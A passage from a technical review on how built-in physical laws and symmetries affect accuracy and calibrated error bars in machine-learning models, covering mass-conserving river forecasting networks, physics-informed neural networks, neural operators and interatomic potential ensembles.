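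A correct symmetry did not reliably improve calibration either. A galaxy's shape class doesn't depend on its orientation, so Berman and colleagues trained an ordinary network and classifiers with 2 to 12 rotations built in. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of rotations, especially on sharp images, but ECE went up and down without steadily improving. The largest of these classifiers had only about 3% more parameters than the ordinary network, so size probably doesn't explain these results.

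The team also measured whether a model misclassifies uncertainty from a lack of knowledge as noise. They define "aleatoric bleed" as the average squared difference between a model's predicted noise variance and the true noise variance. If the outcome has no noise, any predicted noise counts as bleed.

In one test, a model that was equivariant under rotations and reflections had to predict an arrow at each point in space. At a point $x$, it could predict only arrows along the line through $x$ and the origin, because rotating space around that line leaves $x$ in place and so must leave the predicted arrow unchanged. In one dataset, the true arrows were at right angles to this line, so the model's best prediction was no arrow at all. The arrows it predicted were so short that the team enlarged them 100 times to make them visible. It also predicted very high noise, although the data had none.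 In a second dataset, the true arrows lay along the line, and the same model fitted them accurately with much less bleed.

High predicted noise can still trigger a handover if the threshold applies to total variance. But an engineer who accepts the noise estimate will conclude that the task is inherently noisy and will not look for the false assumption.

On molecules, where the symmetry was correct, encoding it had no consistent effect on bleed. Berman and colleagues compared a symmetric and an ordinary network on ten chemical properties that the two predicted with similar accuracy. The ordinary network had less bleed on six and the symmetric network on four. For the energy of one electron orbital, bleed was 3.03 with the symmetry and 0.008 without it. In a separate test on molecular spectra, a symmetric model predicted the curves well but attributed their sharp peaks partly to noise, with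 a bleed of about 17.6.

The theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and Berman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully examine covariate shift. The classification bounds still hold after a shift if recalculated with the new frequencies and labels, because the proofs don't depend on how the model was trained. The experimental results are harder to extend to shifted data. The model with the misplaced arrows learned to predict high variance from its errors during training, which would not be possible for a model whose symmetry fails only in use.

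A correct symmetry offers one exact guarantee under shift. If the model $h$ and the true label $f$ satisfy $h(gx) = h(x)$ and $f(gx) = f(x)$, the model has the same confidence on $gx$ as on $x$, and it is right on $gx$ exactly when it is right on $x$. So if the new data are transformed copies of the old data, the model's ECE does not change, whether it was high or low. For example, if a galaxy classifier has 90-degree rotation symmetry built in and an ECE of 0.05 on a set of images, it would have the same ECE on those images turned by 90 degrees.

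### When the rain and the river do not add up

Data can violate a law that holds in the world. Water is conserved, but a river forecaster's records of rain and streamflow rarely balance. Evaporation and seepage into the ground remove water that nobody measures, springs and human water use can bring in more from outside the basin, and the rainfall figures are estimates.

Many forecasters use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads weather data day by day and updates a set of memory cells. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, designed a mass-conserving version in which each cell stores water. With $x_t$ as the day's rain and $c_{t-1}$ as the water stored the day before, the network computes

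$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t, \qquad c_t = (1-o_t)\odot m_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell.

1. The shares in $i_t$ divide the rain among the cells and add up to 1.
2. The matrix $R_t$ moves stored water between cells. Each of its columns adds up to 1, so no water appears or vanishes.
3. Each cell releases a share $o_t$ of its water and keeps the rest.

Suppose two cells hold 6 and 4 mm of water, and 10 mm of rain adds 7 mm to the first and 3 mm to the second. If no water moves between them, they now hold 13 and 7 mm. If they then release 50% and 10% of their water, 7.2 mm flows out and 12.8 mm remains, which adds up to the original 20 mm. The network learns the shares from data, using other inputs such as temperature.

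River forecasters let the network use one cell as a "trash cell", whose outflow doesn't count as streamflow, to allow for evaporation and other losses. The network has no matching source of extra water. If 90 mm of rain falls but the record shows 60 mm, and the model has 5 mm in storage, it can't forecast more than 65 mm of streamflow, even if the actual streamflow will be 70 mm.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested both networks on 498 river basins in the United States in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022). In the harder of two tests, they trained only on years whose peak flow was of a size expected at least once every five years, and tested on years with rarer floods. They also tested two traditional models: the Sacramento model, which uses simplified equations for soil moisture, and the US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes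 in more detail. The table shows the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The last column shows the median error on the highest 2% of flows.

| Model | Efficiency, ordinary split by date | Efficiency, rare-flood years | Error on highest flows, rare-flood years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
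| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

Efficiency tends to be higher in wet years because flows vary more, so the useful comparison is within each column. Conserving mass made almost no difference with the ordinary split, but it made the forecasts worse in the rare-flood years. Both networks still had higher efficiency than the traditional models in those years. The National Water Model had an advantage because its developers had tuned it on a period that could include rare floods.

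The result surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected the constraint to help with unprecedented rain, which an ordinary LSTM can "forget". They argue that a constraint only narrows the functions a network can learn, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better one. That argument is too narrow for distribution shift, where a constraint can also determine predictions that the training data do not. The two-feature regression showed that this can make those predictions better or worse.

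A 2023 follow-up by Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, examined errors in the rainfall data. It compared the models on 530 basins using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. Daymet's totals are generally higher in the eastern United States and probably overstate the rain there.

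With Daymet, the median efficiency was 0.77 for the LSTM, 0.76 for the mass-conserving version and 0.65 for the Sacramento model. With NLDAS, the figures were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.67. Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass balance does some harm but explains little of the gap between neural networks and traditional models. Both networks learned to compensate for the biased rainfall data. The Sacramento model also conserves mass, but its other fixed equations appear to have reduced its accuracy much more than mass conservation did.

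Other evidence favours the constraint. Hoedt and colleagues reported that their network gave the best predictions of peak flows to date. Frame and colleagues reply that the measure of peak flow is unstable, and that the earlier test did not separate unfamiliar floods from familiar ones. Jiang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Runoff simulation based on mass-conserving LSTM model and its interpretability analysis*, found the mass-conserving version slightly better in the flood season, but they studied only two basins, both in Yunnan, China.

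A larger study, *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, trained a separate model for each basin. When the models trained on the driest years and forecast the wettest, the constraint helped in 318 basins (67%). With only three years of training data, it also made results more stable across random starting weights in 85% of basins. A referee objected that an LSTM needs data from many basins to work well, so the constraint may have helped only because the ordinary networks were weak. Both findings could be true, because a water balance may be a useful substitute for missing data but a handicap once data from hundreds of basins are available.

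The constraint is much more useful when the law holds exactly for the recorded numbers. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add two marked numbers from a list of 100, each between 0 and 0.5. When they raised the upper limit to 5, the mean squared error was 0.8 for the mass-conserving network and 21.4 for the ordinary LSTM. Every input is recorded in this task, unlike in a river basin.

These river studies measured accuracy but not uncertainty. In 2023, Frame and colleagues trained eight copies of each network, but they averaged the forecasts and did not test whether disagreement between copies predicted errors, so it is unknown whether either network would have been less confident before the floods it underestimated. The greater stability in the study of single basins could even be a disadvantage. If it means that separately trained networks agree more closely, an ensemble's estimated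 uncertainty will fall, which is justified only if its errors shrink too.

### Leaving room for the law to fail

The simplest remedy is again to treat the law as probable instead of certain, which also lets the model learn quickly from its handovers. Return to the car that has seen only "keep right" signs, and suppose the engineer allows a 5% chance that the mirror image means the opposite. Suppose also that 1% of labels are wrong. The risk at a "keep right" sign is 1%, so the car acts. At the first mirror image, the risk of reading it as "keep right" is

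$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 = 5.9\%,$$

so the car hands over. If the driver says it means "keep left", the probability that the symmetry fails rises from 5% to 84%. The car hands over once more, and a second such answer raises the probability to 99.8%. After that, the car reads both signs correctly. Two handovers have replaced 53 errors. If the mirror image had meant the same thing, a single handover would have been enough to confirm it.

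This works only if someone has anticipated the failure and the model can still tell the two signs apart. As in the two-feature example, it also depends on the engineer's figure. If that figure were 1%, the car would act and get the first mirror image wrong.

Learning the strength of a constraint from data doesn't avoid that choice when the symmetry is extrinsic. Data containing only "keep right" signs fit equally well whether the mirror image means the same thing or the opposite. If the engineer tunes the strength for accuracy on familiar data, the constraint may even end up strong just because the symmetry makes training easier, as with the ducks. Learning is more promising for rivers, where every day's records contain some evidence about the imbalance. But a tolerance learned in ordinary years could be too small for a rare flood, when rain gauges may be least reliable.

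For rivers, an engineer can instead add an explicit error term to the balance:

$$\text{change in storage} = (\text{recorded rain} + e) - \text{streamflow} - \text{losses}.$$

Unlike the trash cell, the error term $e$ can add water as well as remove it. Suppose its standard deviation is 25% of the recorded rain, or 15 mm for a storm recorded at 60 mm and 50 mm for one recorded at 200 mm. If 80% of the rain reaches the river, $e$ alone gives the streamflow forecast a standard deviation of 12 mm for the smaller storm and 40 mm for the larger one. The forecast becomes less certain as the storm grows, so the largest storms are the most likely to trigger a handover.

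$e$ is hard to separate from the losses because either can account for missing water. If 10 mm is missing from the river, either the rain record was too high or the water evaporated, and we can't tell which from records of rain and streamflow alone. An error term with no limit on its size can also absorb every other fault in the model, much as predicted noise did for the misplaced arrows. It therefore helps to set its size from separate evidence, such as a comparison of two rainfall datasets. Where Daymet and NLDAS disagree by 20%, at least one must be wrong by roughly 10% or more. But both can be wrong even where they agree, for example if a storm falls between the rain gauges.

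## How do physics-informed neural networks fail, and do their error bars show it?

The river networks could not break conservation of mass. A physics-informed neural network can fail in more ways, because training only penalises violations of its equation. Training may miss the solution even when the equation is right, or the network may find the solution but depart from it where training did not enforce the equation. The equation may also have several solutions or the wrong coefficients. Error bars are useful for deferral only if they widen in these cases.

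### When training misses the solution

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed how easily training can fail. One of their tests used the convection equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0,$$

which moves a wave along at speed $\beta$ without changing its shape. The wave started as $\sin x$, so the exact solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$. The network did well at low speeds, but for $\beta$ above 10 its relative error was almost 100%. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error was 50% in one setting and 93% in a harder one.

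A network that predicted zero everywhere would also have a relative error of 100%, and the loss can push training in that direction. The zero function satisfies the convection equation exactly and violates only the starting condition, with a mean squared error of 0.5. A motionless wave with the right starting shape violates only the equation, with a residual of $\beta\cos x$ and a mean square of $\beta^2/2$. At $\beta = 1$ the two wrong answers have the same loss, but at $\beta = 50$ the motionless wave's loss is 1,250 and the zero function's is still 0.5. Training can therefore greatly reduce the loss by flattening the wave before the network has learned to move it. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) describes the imbalance as a ratio of gradients, with the residual term's gradient much larger in hard cases than those of the boundary and starting terms combined.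 Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that giving the equation less weight made the loss easier to minimise but led to solutions that violated the equation.

Poor conditioning is a related problem. The condition number of a loss is the ratio of its steepest curvature to its flattest. Plain gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so in the flattest direction it needs about as many steps as the condition number to cut the error by a factor of 2.7. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Surrogate for Oxygen Vacancy Dynamics in epitaxial SrTiO3* (2026) puts the condition numbers of physics-informed losses at around $10^{16}$. The popular optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which helps little when a flat direction combines many weights. When several equations compete, according to *PINND* (2026), Adam makes progress on one at the expense of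 the others. SOAP, a newer optimiser, also accounts for how weights within each layer interact.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the network was flexible enough to represent the solution but that the optimisation failed to find it. When they raised $\beta$ gradually during training, or trained on one stretch of time after another, the same network's error fell by up to one or two orders of magnitude. Recent results support their diagnosis. *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026) trained a small network first with SOAP and then with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature across all the weights together. The relative error was about 0.002% or less on six of nine equations and between 0.4% and 0.9% on the other three, which included a chaotic equation and one for an unstable fluid. On the heat equation, adding the quasi-Newton stage cut the error about 17,000-fold.

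A method that succeeds on a benchmark may still fail at other coefficients. *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) notes that SOAP's earlier record results on ten equations each used one fixed set of coefficients, while the failures in 2021 appeared as the coefficients grew. He and Yuan tested convection at $\beta = 50$ with L-BFGS, an older quasi-Newton method, and counted a relative error below 5% as a success. An ordinary network failed in all five runs with single-precision arithmetic and in four of five with double precision. A network that predicts short overlapping sequences, with an extra penalty when the sequences disagree, succeeded in three of five runs with double precision, and in none without the penalty.

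An ensemble would expose some of these failures. The five double-precision runs with the extra penalty had errors from 0.5% to 129%, so those networks must disagree widely. But the ordinary network's five single-precision runs all had errors of 80% or more. If they all flattened the wave, they would agree on a wrong answer. A low loss doesn't prove success either, because infinitely many wrong functions satisfy the equation exactly at any finite set of collocation points. For example, a wave that vanishes between the starting time and the earliest collocation point can have a loss of zero.

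### Where nobody enforced the equation

An equation and its starting condition can determine the solution for all later times, but they constrain the network only where there are collocation points. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025), in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, enforced three equations from time 0 to 0.5 and measured the error from 0.8 to 1. To reduce this error, they replaced the last layer's activation function with a combination of functions whose proportions the network learned. After the initial training, they calculated the residual at thousands of points and retrained only the last layer on the 80 points with the largest residuals. Results were best when these points lay between times 0.5 and 0.8.

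| Equation | Standard network | Retraining only | Retraining and new activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow-water waves) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Burgers (steepening waves) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The figures are relative errors, and the full method reduced them by 40% on average. Retraining alone reduced them by only 11% to 15%. The remaining errors of 6% to 12% are large. On equations of the same three types, von Bargen and colleagues had errors below 0.003% where they enforced the equation throughout, although they also used different networks and training.

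Collocation points need no measurements, so an engineer can often avoid extrapolating by enforcing the equation wherever the network will be used. In *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a short time interval for a rod heated at one end. Its $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.97 just after that interval but only 0.60 just before it. Running the heat equation backwards is hard because heat flow smooths out sharp temperature differences, so small errors in the later temperatures correspond to large errors in the earlier ones.

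An improved version raised the earlier figure to 0.9997. It used a logarithmic time scale and satisfied the boundary conditions exactly. It had no data from before the training window, but it had collocation points there and used the known starting temperature, so it was not extrapolating beyond the region where its physics was enforced. Yadav and colleagues could see the original failure only because the rod has an exact solution. They note that in practice an engineer without one could not detect it.

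### How the residual sets the width of an error bar

A Bayesian physics-informed network gets its error bars from a posterior over its weights $\theta$. It treats the equation as data, much as Sam and colleagues treated their energy rule, with an imaginary measurement of zero for the residual $r_\theta(z_k)$ at each collocation point $z_k$. If the assumed noise has standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the posterior is

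$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}, \text{equation}) \;\propto\; p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N_r} r_\theta(z_k)^2\Bigr)\,p(\theta).$$

The middle factor is the likelihood of the residual. Nobody has really measured the residual, so the engineer has to choose $\sigma_r$.

That choice can determine the error bars almost by itself. For example, a car braking from 15 metres per second might be modelled as $v(t) = 15 - wt$, with one unknown weight $w$. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the equation is $dv/dt = -7.8$, so the size of the residual is $|w - 7.8|$ at every collocation point. With a flat prior and no speed measurements, the posterior for $w$ has mean 7.8 and standard deviation $\sigma_r/\sqrt{N_r}$. If $\sigma_r = 0.1$ and there are 100 collocation points, the predicted speed after one second is 7.2 metres per second, with a standard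 deviation of 0.01. Using 10,000 points would cut the standard deviation to 0.001, although the extra points only repeat the same equation.

Suppose the road is icy and the true coefficient is 0.2. The car's speed after one second is then 13.0 metres per second, so the prediction is 5.9 too low, or about 590 standard deviations. Averaging in 100 speed readings taken after one second, each with noise of 0.5 metres per second, would raise the prediction by only 0.23, because the 100 imaginary measurements of the residual are much more precise than the readings.

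The engineer can avoid this by treating the friction coefficient as another unknown. If the coefficient's prior has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the predicted speed has a standard deviation of about 2.0 before any measurement. A single reading of 13.0 would move the prediction to 12.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The equation still links friction to speed, but $\sigma_r$ no longer has to account for uncertainty about the road.

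The same reasoning applies approximately to a network with many weights. Near the best-fitting weights, the variance of a prediction is

$$\sigma^2(x) \approx g(x)^\top H^{-1} g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ describes how strongly the prediction at $x$ responds to each weight and $H$ is the curvature of the negative log posterior. The residual's contribution to $H$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_r^2$. Where the equation dominates, halving $\sigma_r$ therefore halves the error bars, whether or not the equation is right.

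### Can a law justify narrow error bars?

Landgren and Taylor (2025), in *Predictions with limited data*, argue that it can. If a law rules out almost every function, the posterior should be narrow even with little data, and what looks like overconfidence may be, in their words, "a feature and not a bug". They trained Bayesian physics-informed networks on three equations. The main one describes an entangling surface, which physicists use to calculate quantum entanglement. It has two branches of solutions, and each branch got its own network. The second is a Liouville-type equation,

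$$u'' + e^u = 0, \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0,$$

and the third is the Van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillator with uneven damping:

$$u'' - \mu(1-u^2)u' + u = 0, \qquad u(0) = 2,\; u'(0) = 0.$$

The networks were overconfident on all three problems by the usual tests. On the entangling surface, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, at every stated level for one branch and at most levels for the other. On the Liouville equation, the errors divided by the predicted standard deviations were mostly on one side of zero. On the Van der Pol equation, the predictions became less accurate further from the starting time, even though there were collocation points throughout.

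To find out where the law is responsible for the narrow error bars, Landgren and Taylor define an information density,

$$I(x) = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \chi_i}{\partial u}\right|^2,$$

where each $\chi_i$ is the residual of the equation or of another condition. It is large where a small change in the prediction would violate the law badly. They then divide its total by the total variance to get the physics-constraint coupling,

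$$\mathrm{PCC} = \frac{\int I(x)\,dx}{\int \sigma^2(x)\,dx}.$$

They treat high confidence as suspicious where information density is low and as more likely to be justified where it is high. For the Liouville equation, $I(x) = e^{2u(x)}$ and the PCC was about 1,000.

A law can justify narrow error bars. If the friction coefficient really is 0.8, the braking model needs no speed measurements. But its errors would then be small too, and the calibration tests showed errors that were too large for the error bars. The law explains why the error bars are narrow, but that doesn't make them correct. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, a guide to statistical standards for machine learning in physics, state the stricter rule that narrow error bars are useful only if someone can show that they are calibrated. An error of 0.001 with an error bar of 0.0001 is harmless if only errors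 above 0.1 matter. That may be true of some of these predictions, but the engineer would need evidence about the size of the errors, which the PCC does not provide.

The training settings may also have contributed to the narrow error bars. On the entangling surface, Landgren and Taylor gave a weight of one millionth to the term that keeps the posterior close to the prior. If the residual term is a mean over 200 collocation points and has a weight of 1, this is equivalent to assuming a residual noise of 0.01. They also found that giving the residual more weight generally made the predictions less accurate. According to the variance formula, this should also make the error bars narrower.

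The Liouville equation offers a sharper test of the PCC, because it has two solutions. Both have the form

$$u(x) = 2\ln\frac{\cosh(\theta/4)}{\cosh\bigl(\theta(x-\tfrac12)/2\bigr)}, \qquad \theta = \sqrt2\,\cosh(\theta/4),$$

and the condition on $\theta$ (here a number, not the weights) holds for about 1.52 and 10.94. The first solution peaks at 0.14 and the second at 4.09. Both satisfy the equation and the boundary conditions exactly. Landgren and Taylor themselves warn that a physics-informed network may settle on an arbitrary branch when the solution is not unique.

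Suppose a network converges to the lower solution with an average variance of 0.0012. The integral of $e^{2u}$ is about 1.21, which gives a PCC of about 1,000, as in their test. If the physical system is on the upper branch, the prediction at the peak is off by more than 100 standard deviations, but the PCC is the same. A network that wrongly converged to the upper solution with the same variance would look even better, with a PCC of about 730,000, because the integral there is about 873.

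The PCC can't detect wrong coefficients either, because it is calculated from the assumed equation, the prediction and the variance, without any comparison with the truth. The braking model's predictions and variance are the same on ice as on asphalt, so its PCC is too. Because the variance is in the denominator, narrowing the error bars without justification raises the PCC. Landgren and Taylor offer the PCC as a way to tell justifiably narrow error bars from miscalibrated ones, but it can only show where the assumed law is narrowing the posterior.

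For the two-solution problem, the engineer could train from many different starting weights and see whether some networks reach the other branch. The error bars would then have to describe two separate possibilities, because the average of the two peaks, 2.1, matches neither solution. A single rough measurement near the middle would show which solution is correct.

### Recalibrating with measured points

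Conformal prediction makes this kind of checking systematic. In *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Yu, Ho and Wang (2025) divided the error at each calibration point by the network's uncertainty estimate there. They used these ratios to find how much to scale the error bars so that they covered the required share of calibration points, then scaled every error bar by that factor. The table shows coverage on a two-dimensional Allen–Cahn equation with a target of 95%.

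| Source of the original error bars | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to training points | 100% | 96% |
| Distance in the network's last hidden layer | 84% | 95% |
| Dropout | 42% | 97% |
| Bayesian, variational approximation | 99% | 94% |
| Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76% | 95% |

The differences in the last column could easily be chance, because there were only 100 test points. The two Bayesian methods erred in opposite directions on the same equation, so an engineer can't infer from a network being Bayesian whether to widen or narrow its error bars. The worst case was a three-dimensional Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves. Error bars based on distance in the last hidden layer covered 12% of the true values before the correction and 92% after it.

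Yu and colleagues calibrated their intervals with 30 labelled points for a one-dimensional equation, 100 in two dimensions and 200 in three. They kept these points out of training and drew them at random from the same region as the test points. When they added extra noise in three patches of a one-dimensional problem, ordinary conformal intervals covered 94% of cases overall but only 76% in the patches. A local version, which uses the training data to learn where errors tend to be large, raised coverage there to 94% and made the intervals about 30% narrower on average.

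Neither version would give reliable intervals outside the region that supplied the calibration points, as with the calibration stops on dry asphalt. If the labelled points come from the region of interest, the method works whatever the cause of the errors, including a wrong coefficient or the wrong branch. In the braking example, calibrating on 30 speed readings from ice would widen the 95% interval from a few hundredths of a metre per second to about 7 metres per second either way, enough to trigger a handover. But the same readings would determine the friction coefficient to within about 0.01, so an engineer who has them would do better to correct the equation.

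## Do built-in physical laws give reliable error bars outside the training range?

A physics-informed network usually solves an equation for one set of coefficients, so it must be retrained for a new wave speed or friction coefficient. A neural operator learns a family of solutions from simulations with many different coefficients. It can then map a new coefficient directly to a solution, often orders of magnitude faster than a conventional solver. Engineers can still fall back on the conventional solver, provided the operator's error bars show when it is needed.

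Error bars matter most for coefficients outside the training range. The review *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) puts the error of a popular design, the Fourier neural operator, at 1–2% inside the range and 10–20% outside it. Very little of this error is noise, because a simulation always gives the same output for the same inputs. The uncertainty is therefore mostly epistemic, as *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) points out.

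### Heat that spreads faster than in training

Mouli and colleagues trained Fourier neural operators on 400 solutions of the heat equation with diffusivities (how fast heat spreads) between 1 and 5, then tested them on diffusivities between 7 and 8. They compared four standard sources of error bars: a Bayesian approximation for the last layer, dropout, a network that outputs its own variance, and an ensemble of ten networks. At three standard deviations, only the ensemble's error bars contained the true solution, while the other three methods gave narrow error bars around inaccurate predictions.

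To compare the methods, the team used a score that measures how closely the error bars follow the errors. If $e_i$ is the absolute error at point $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted standard deviation there, the score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}(\tau\sigma_i) - \operatorname{mean}(e_i)}{\max(e_i) - \operatorname{mean}(e_i)},$$

where $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the ratios $e_i/\sigma_i$. If the standard deviations are exactly proportional to the errors, $\tau\sigma_i$ equals $e_i$ everywhere and the score is 0. If they are the same everywhere, the score is usually close to 1. On the heat equation, the ensemble scored about 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8.

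Making every error bar ten times narrower would not change the score, because $\tau$ would become ten times larger. A score of 0.05 therefore shows that the error bars are wide in the right places, but not that they are wide enough for a fixed handover threshold.

Mouli and colleagues examined the ten networks to find out why the ensemble did so well. The networks had learned very different weights, and their intermediate outputs differed even on familiar inputs. Each network's last layer removed these differences on familiar inputs, because training had pushed every network towards the same known solution. Training had not made the last layers agree on unfamiliar inputs, so the differences remained in the final predictions.

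Running ten networks uses up much of the time that a neural operator saves. The team's cheaper alternative, DiverseNO, is a single network with several output layers, or heads. Training minimises

$$\text{average error of the heads} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{average squared distance between their weights},$$

so the heads must fit the training data while staying as different as possible. DiverseNO's scores were 2 to 70 times better than those of the three cheaper methods and similar to the ensemble's. For a similar amount of computation, its squared error was 49% to 80% lower than the ensemble's.

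The engineer has to choose $\lambda$. Choosing it only for accuracy on familiar data would lead to zero, so Mouli and colleagues took the largest value that kept the squared error on that data within 10% of the best, a tolerance they call arbitrary. A 20% tolerance would allow more disagreement at a diffusivity of 8, though the true error there might be no larger. The width of DiverseNO's error bars therefore needs checking against real solutions from the new range.

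### The right total and the wrong solution

None of these operators had a conservation law built in, and their predictions violated conservation outside the training range. The typical violation was about 0.01 on the heat equation, 0.3 on the porous medium equation and 0.4 on the Stefan problem. Mouli and colleagues then applied the ProbConserv correction, which changes the least certain parts of a prediction most. This reduced the violation to zero for every method on every equation.

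The correction's effect on accuracy was much less consistent. On the heat equation, it helped every method, and across the tests it improved DiverseNO's accuracy by up to 34%. On the harder equations, the result depended on the error bars. Even under a small shift, the correction increased the squared error of the network that outputs its own variance by 1,300% on the porous medium equation and by 31% on the Stefan problem. With the Bayesian approximation, the correction to one Stefan solution mostly changed a region that was already accurate and left a large dip elsewhere. Under large shifts on the two harder equations, errors stayed high for all the methods, at around 0.01, although every corrected prediction satisfied the law exactly.

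A conservation law fixes only the total, so if an operator predicts the temperature at 100 points along a rod, the law supplies one equation for 100 unknowns. If every prediction is 10 degrees too high, the total is wrong, and the correction removes the whole error when the error bars are equal. If the left half is 10 degrees too warm and the right half 10 degrees too cold, the total is already right, so the correction changes nothing.

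The law has just as little effect on the error bars. If the errors in the 100 predictions are independent and have equal variance, the correction reduces each variance by 1%. The remaining 99% still comes from the network and is no more reliable than before.

### Conservation built in from the start

Correcting a finished prediction might be a weak way to use a law. Prakash and Klasky built three versions of a model and tested them well outside their training range: one with no conservation law, one with a penalty for violating it, and one with exact conservation. In one test, a block of material moved along a line at constant speed. The training speeds ran from 0.8 to 1.2 and the test speeds from 0.4 to 1.6, and the block's height and starting position also varied more widely than in training.

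With sparse and noisy training data, using the law improved accuracy, but the error bars were about equally good in all three versions. The correlation between error and predicted standard deviation averaged about 0.7, and coverage was similar too.

In one case far outside the training range, the exact version's prediction did not match the true solution at all. Its standard deviation also grew, so its intervals still covered the true solution over most of the domain. The wider intervals came from the distance-based variance that all three versions share, not from the physical law.

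On the shallow-water equations, the version without the law had the best correlation and coverage when the training data were clean, although its predictions were slightly less accurate. A more accurate model can therefore have less informative error bars. These test cases came from inside the training range, so they don't show what would happen outside it.

Another recent method measures an input's familiarity separately from the prediction. In *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026) left a trained neural operator unchanged and fitted a Gaussian process to its errors, using the operator's internal features to decide which inputs are similar. On five equations solved over regions of varying shape, the method's calibration was competitive with that of ensembles and took a fraction of the computation. The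 method also remained robust on unfamiliar shapes.

### Atoms and exact symmetries

A single conserved total is a weak constraint, so a stronger one might do better. Machine-learned interatomic potentials are a good test. These networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, and chemists use them in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Shifting or rotating the whole arrangement, or swapping two identical atoms, doesn't change the energy, and the forces rotate with the atoms. Many potentials build in all three symmetries. Many also calculate the forces from the slope of the predicted energy, which makes a simulation conserve energy apart from numerical error. Unlike the water balance of a river, these laws hold exactly in the data.

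Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023), in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, trained an ensemble of 30 equivariant neural networks on simulations of liquid silicon. Atoms in a liquid pass through many different arrangements, so the team expected the training data to cover much of what happens in a solid. On new samples of the liquid, errors were small and the ensemble's spread was roughly the right size. On eight crystal structures, errors reached about five times the standard deviation, and the ensemble picked the wrong structure as the most stable. For a crystal with one atom missing, the predicted energy of the defect was off by around 1 electronvolt (eV), and the true value was never inside the error bars.

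The ensemble had similar uncertainty on two of the crystal structures, but it was accurate on one and inaccurate on the other. No uncertainty threshold could have accepted the accurate prediction and sent the other structure to a quantum calculation, and widening all the error bars would not have solved the problem.

The networks' errors were strongly correlated. On held-out samples of the liquid, the correlation between two members' errors averaged 0.85, and training on different subsets of the data didn't reduce it. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each member's error averages zero and has variance $v$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. For $M$ members,

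$$\text{expected variance between members} = (1-\rho)\,v, \qquad \text{squared error of their average} = \Bigl(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Bigr)v.$$

With $\rho = 0.85$ and $M = 30$, the variance across ensemble members is $0.15v$ and the mean squared error of their average is $0.855v$, so the typical error is about 2.4 times the standard deviation. Adding more members would barely help, and building the same symmetry into every member doesn't make their remaining errors less correlated.

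Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, found similar problems with carbon. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways: resampling the data, applying dropout, changing the random starting weights, and saving one network at different stages of training. The inputs described each atom's surroundings in a way that respects the symmetries. The training data included graphene, graphite and diamond. The four ensembles performed similarly on held-out examples.

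The team then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10%. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the normal spacing, but farther from it, the errors often grew faster than the error bars. For diamond, most true energies lay outside the error bars. As the crystal stretched, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, and the uncertainty stayed low. Although diamond was in the training data, the atomic surroundings in the test crystals barely overlapped with those in training.

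The symmetries cover only shifts, rotations and swaps, so they do not relate a stretched crystal to a normal one. If an atom has ten neighbours, it takes 30 coordinates to describe their positions. Rotational symmetry removes three, and the network has to learn from data how the energy depends on the other 27.

### Other sources of error bars

A model that is too simple will keep making some errors however much data the engineer collects. Suppose the true values are 1 and 3, equally often and without noise, but the model can only predict a single constant. As the data grow, ordinary Bayesian inference settles on 2 and the uncertainty about that constant shrinks towards zero, even though every prediction is off by 1.

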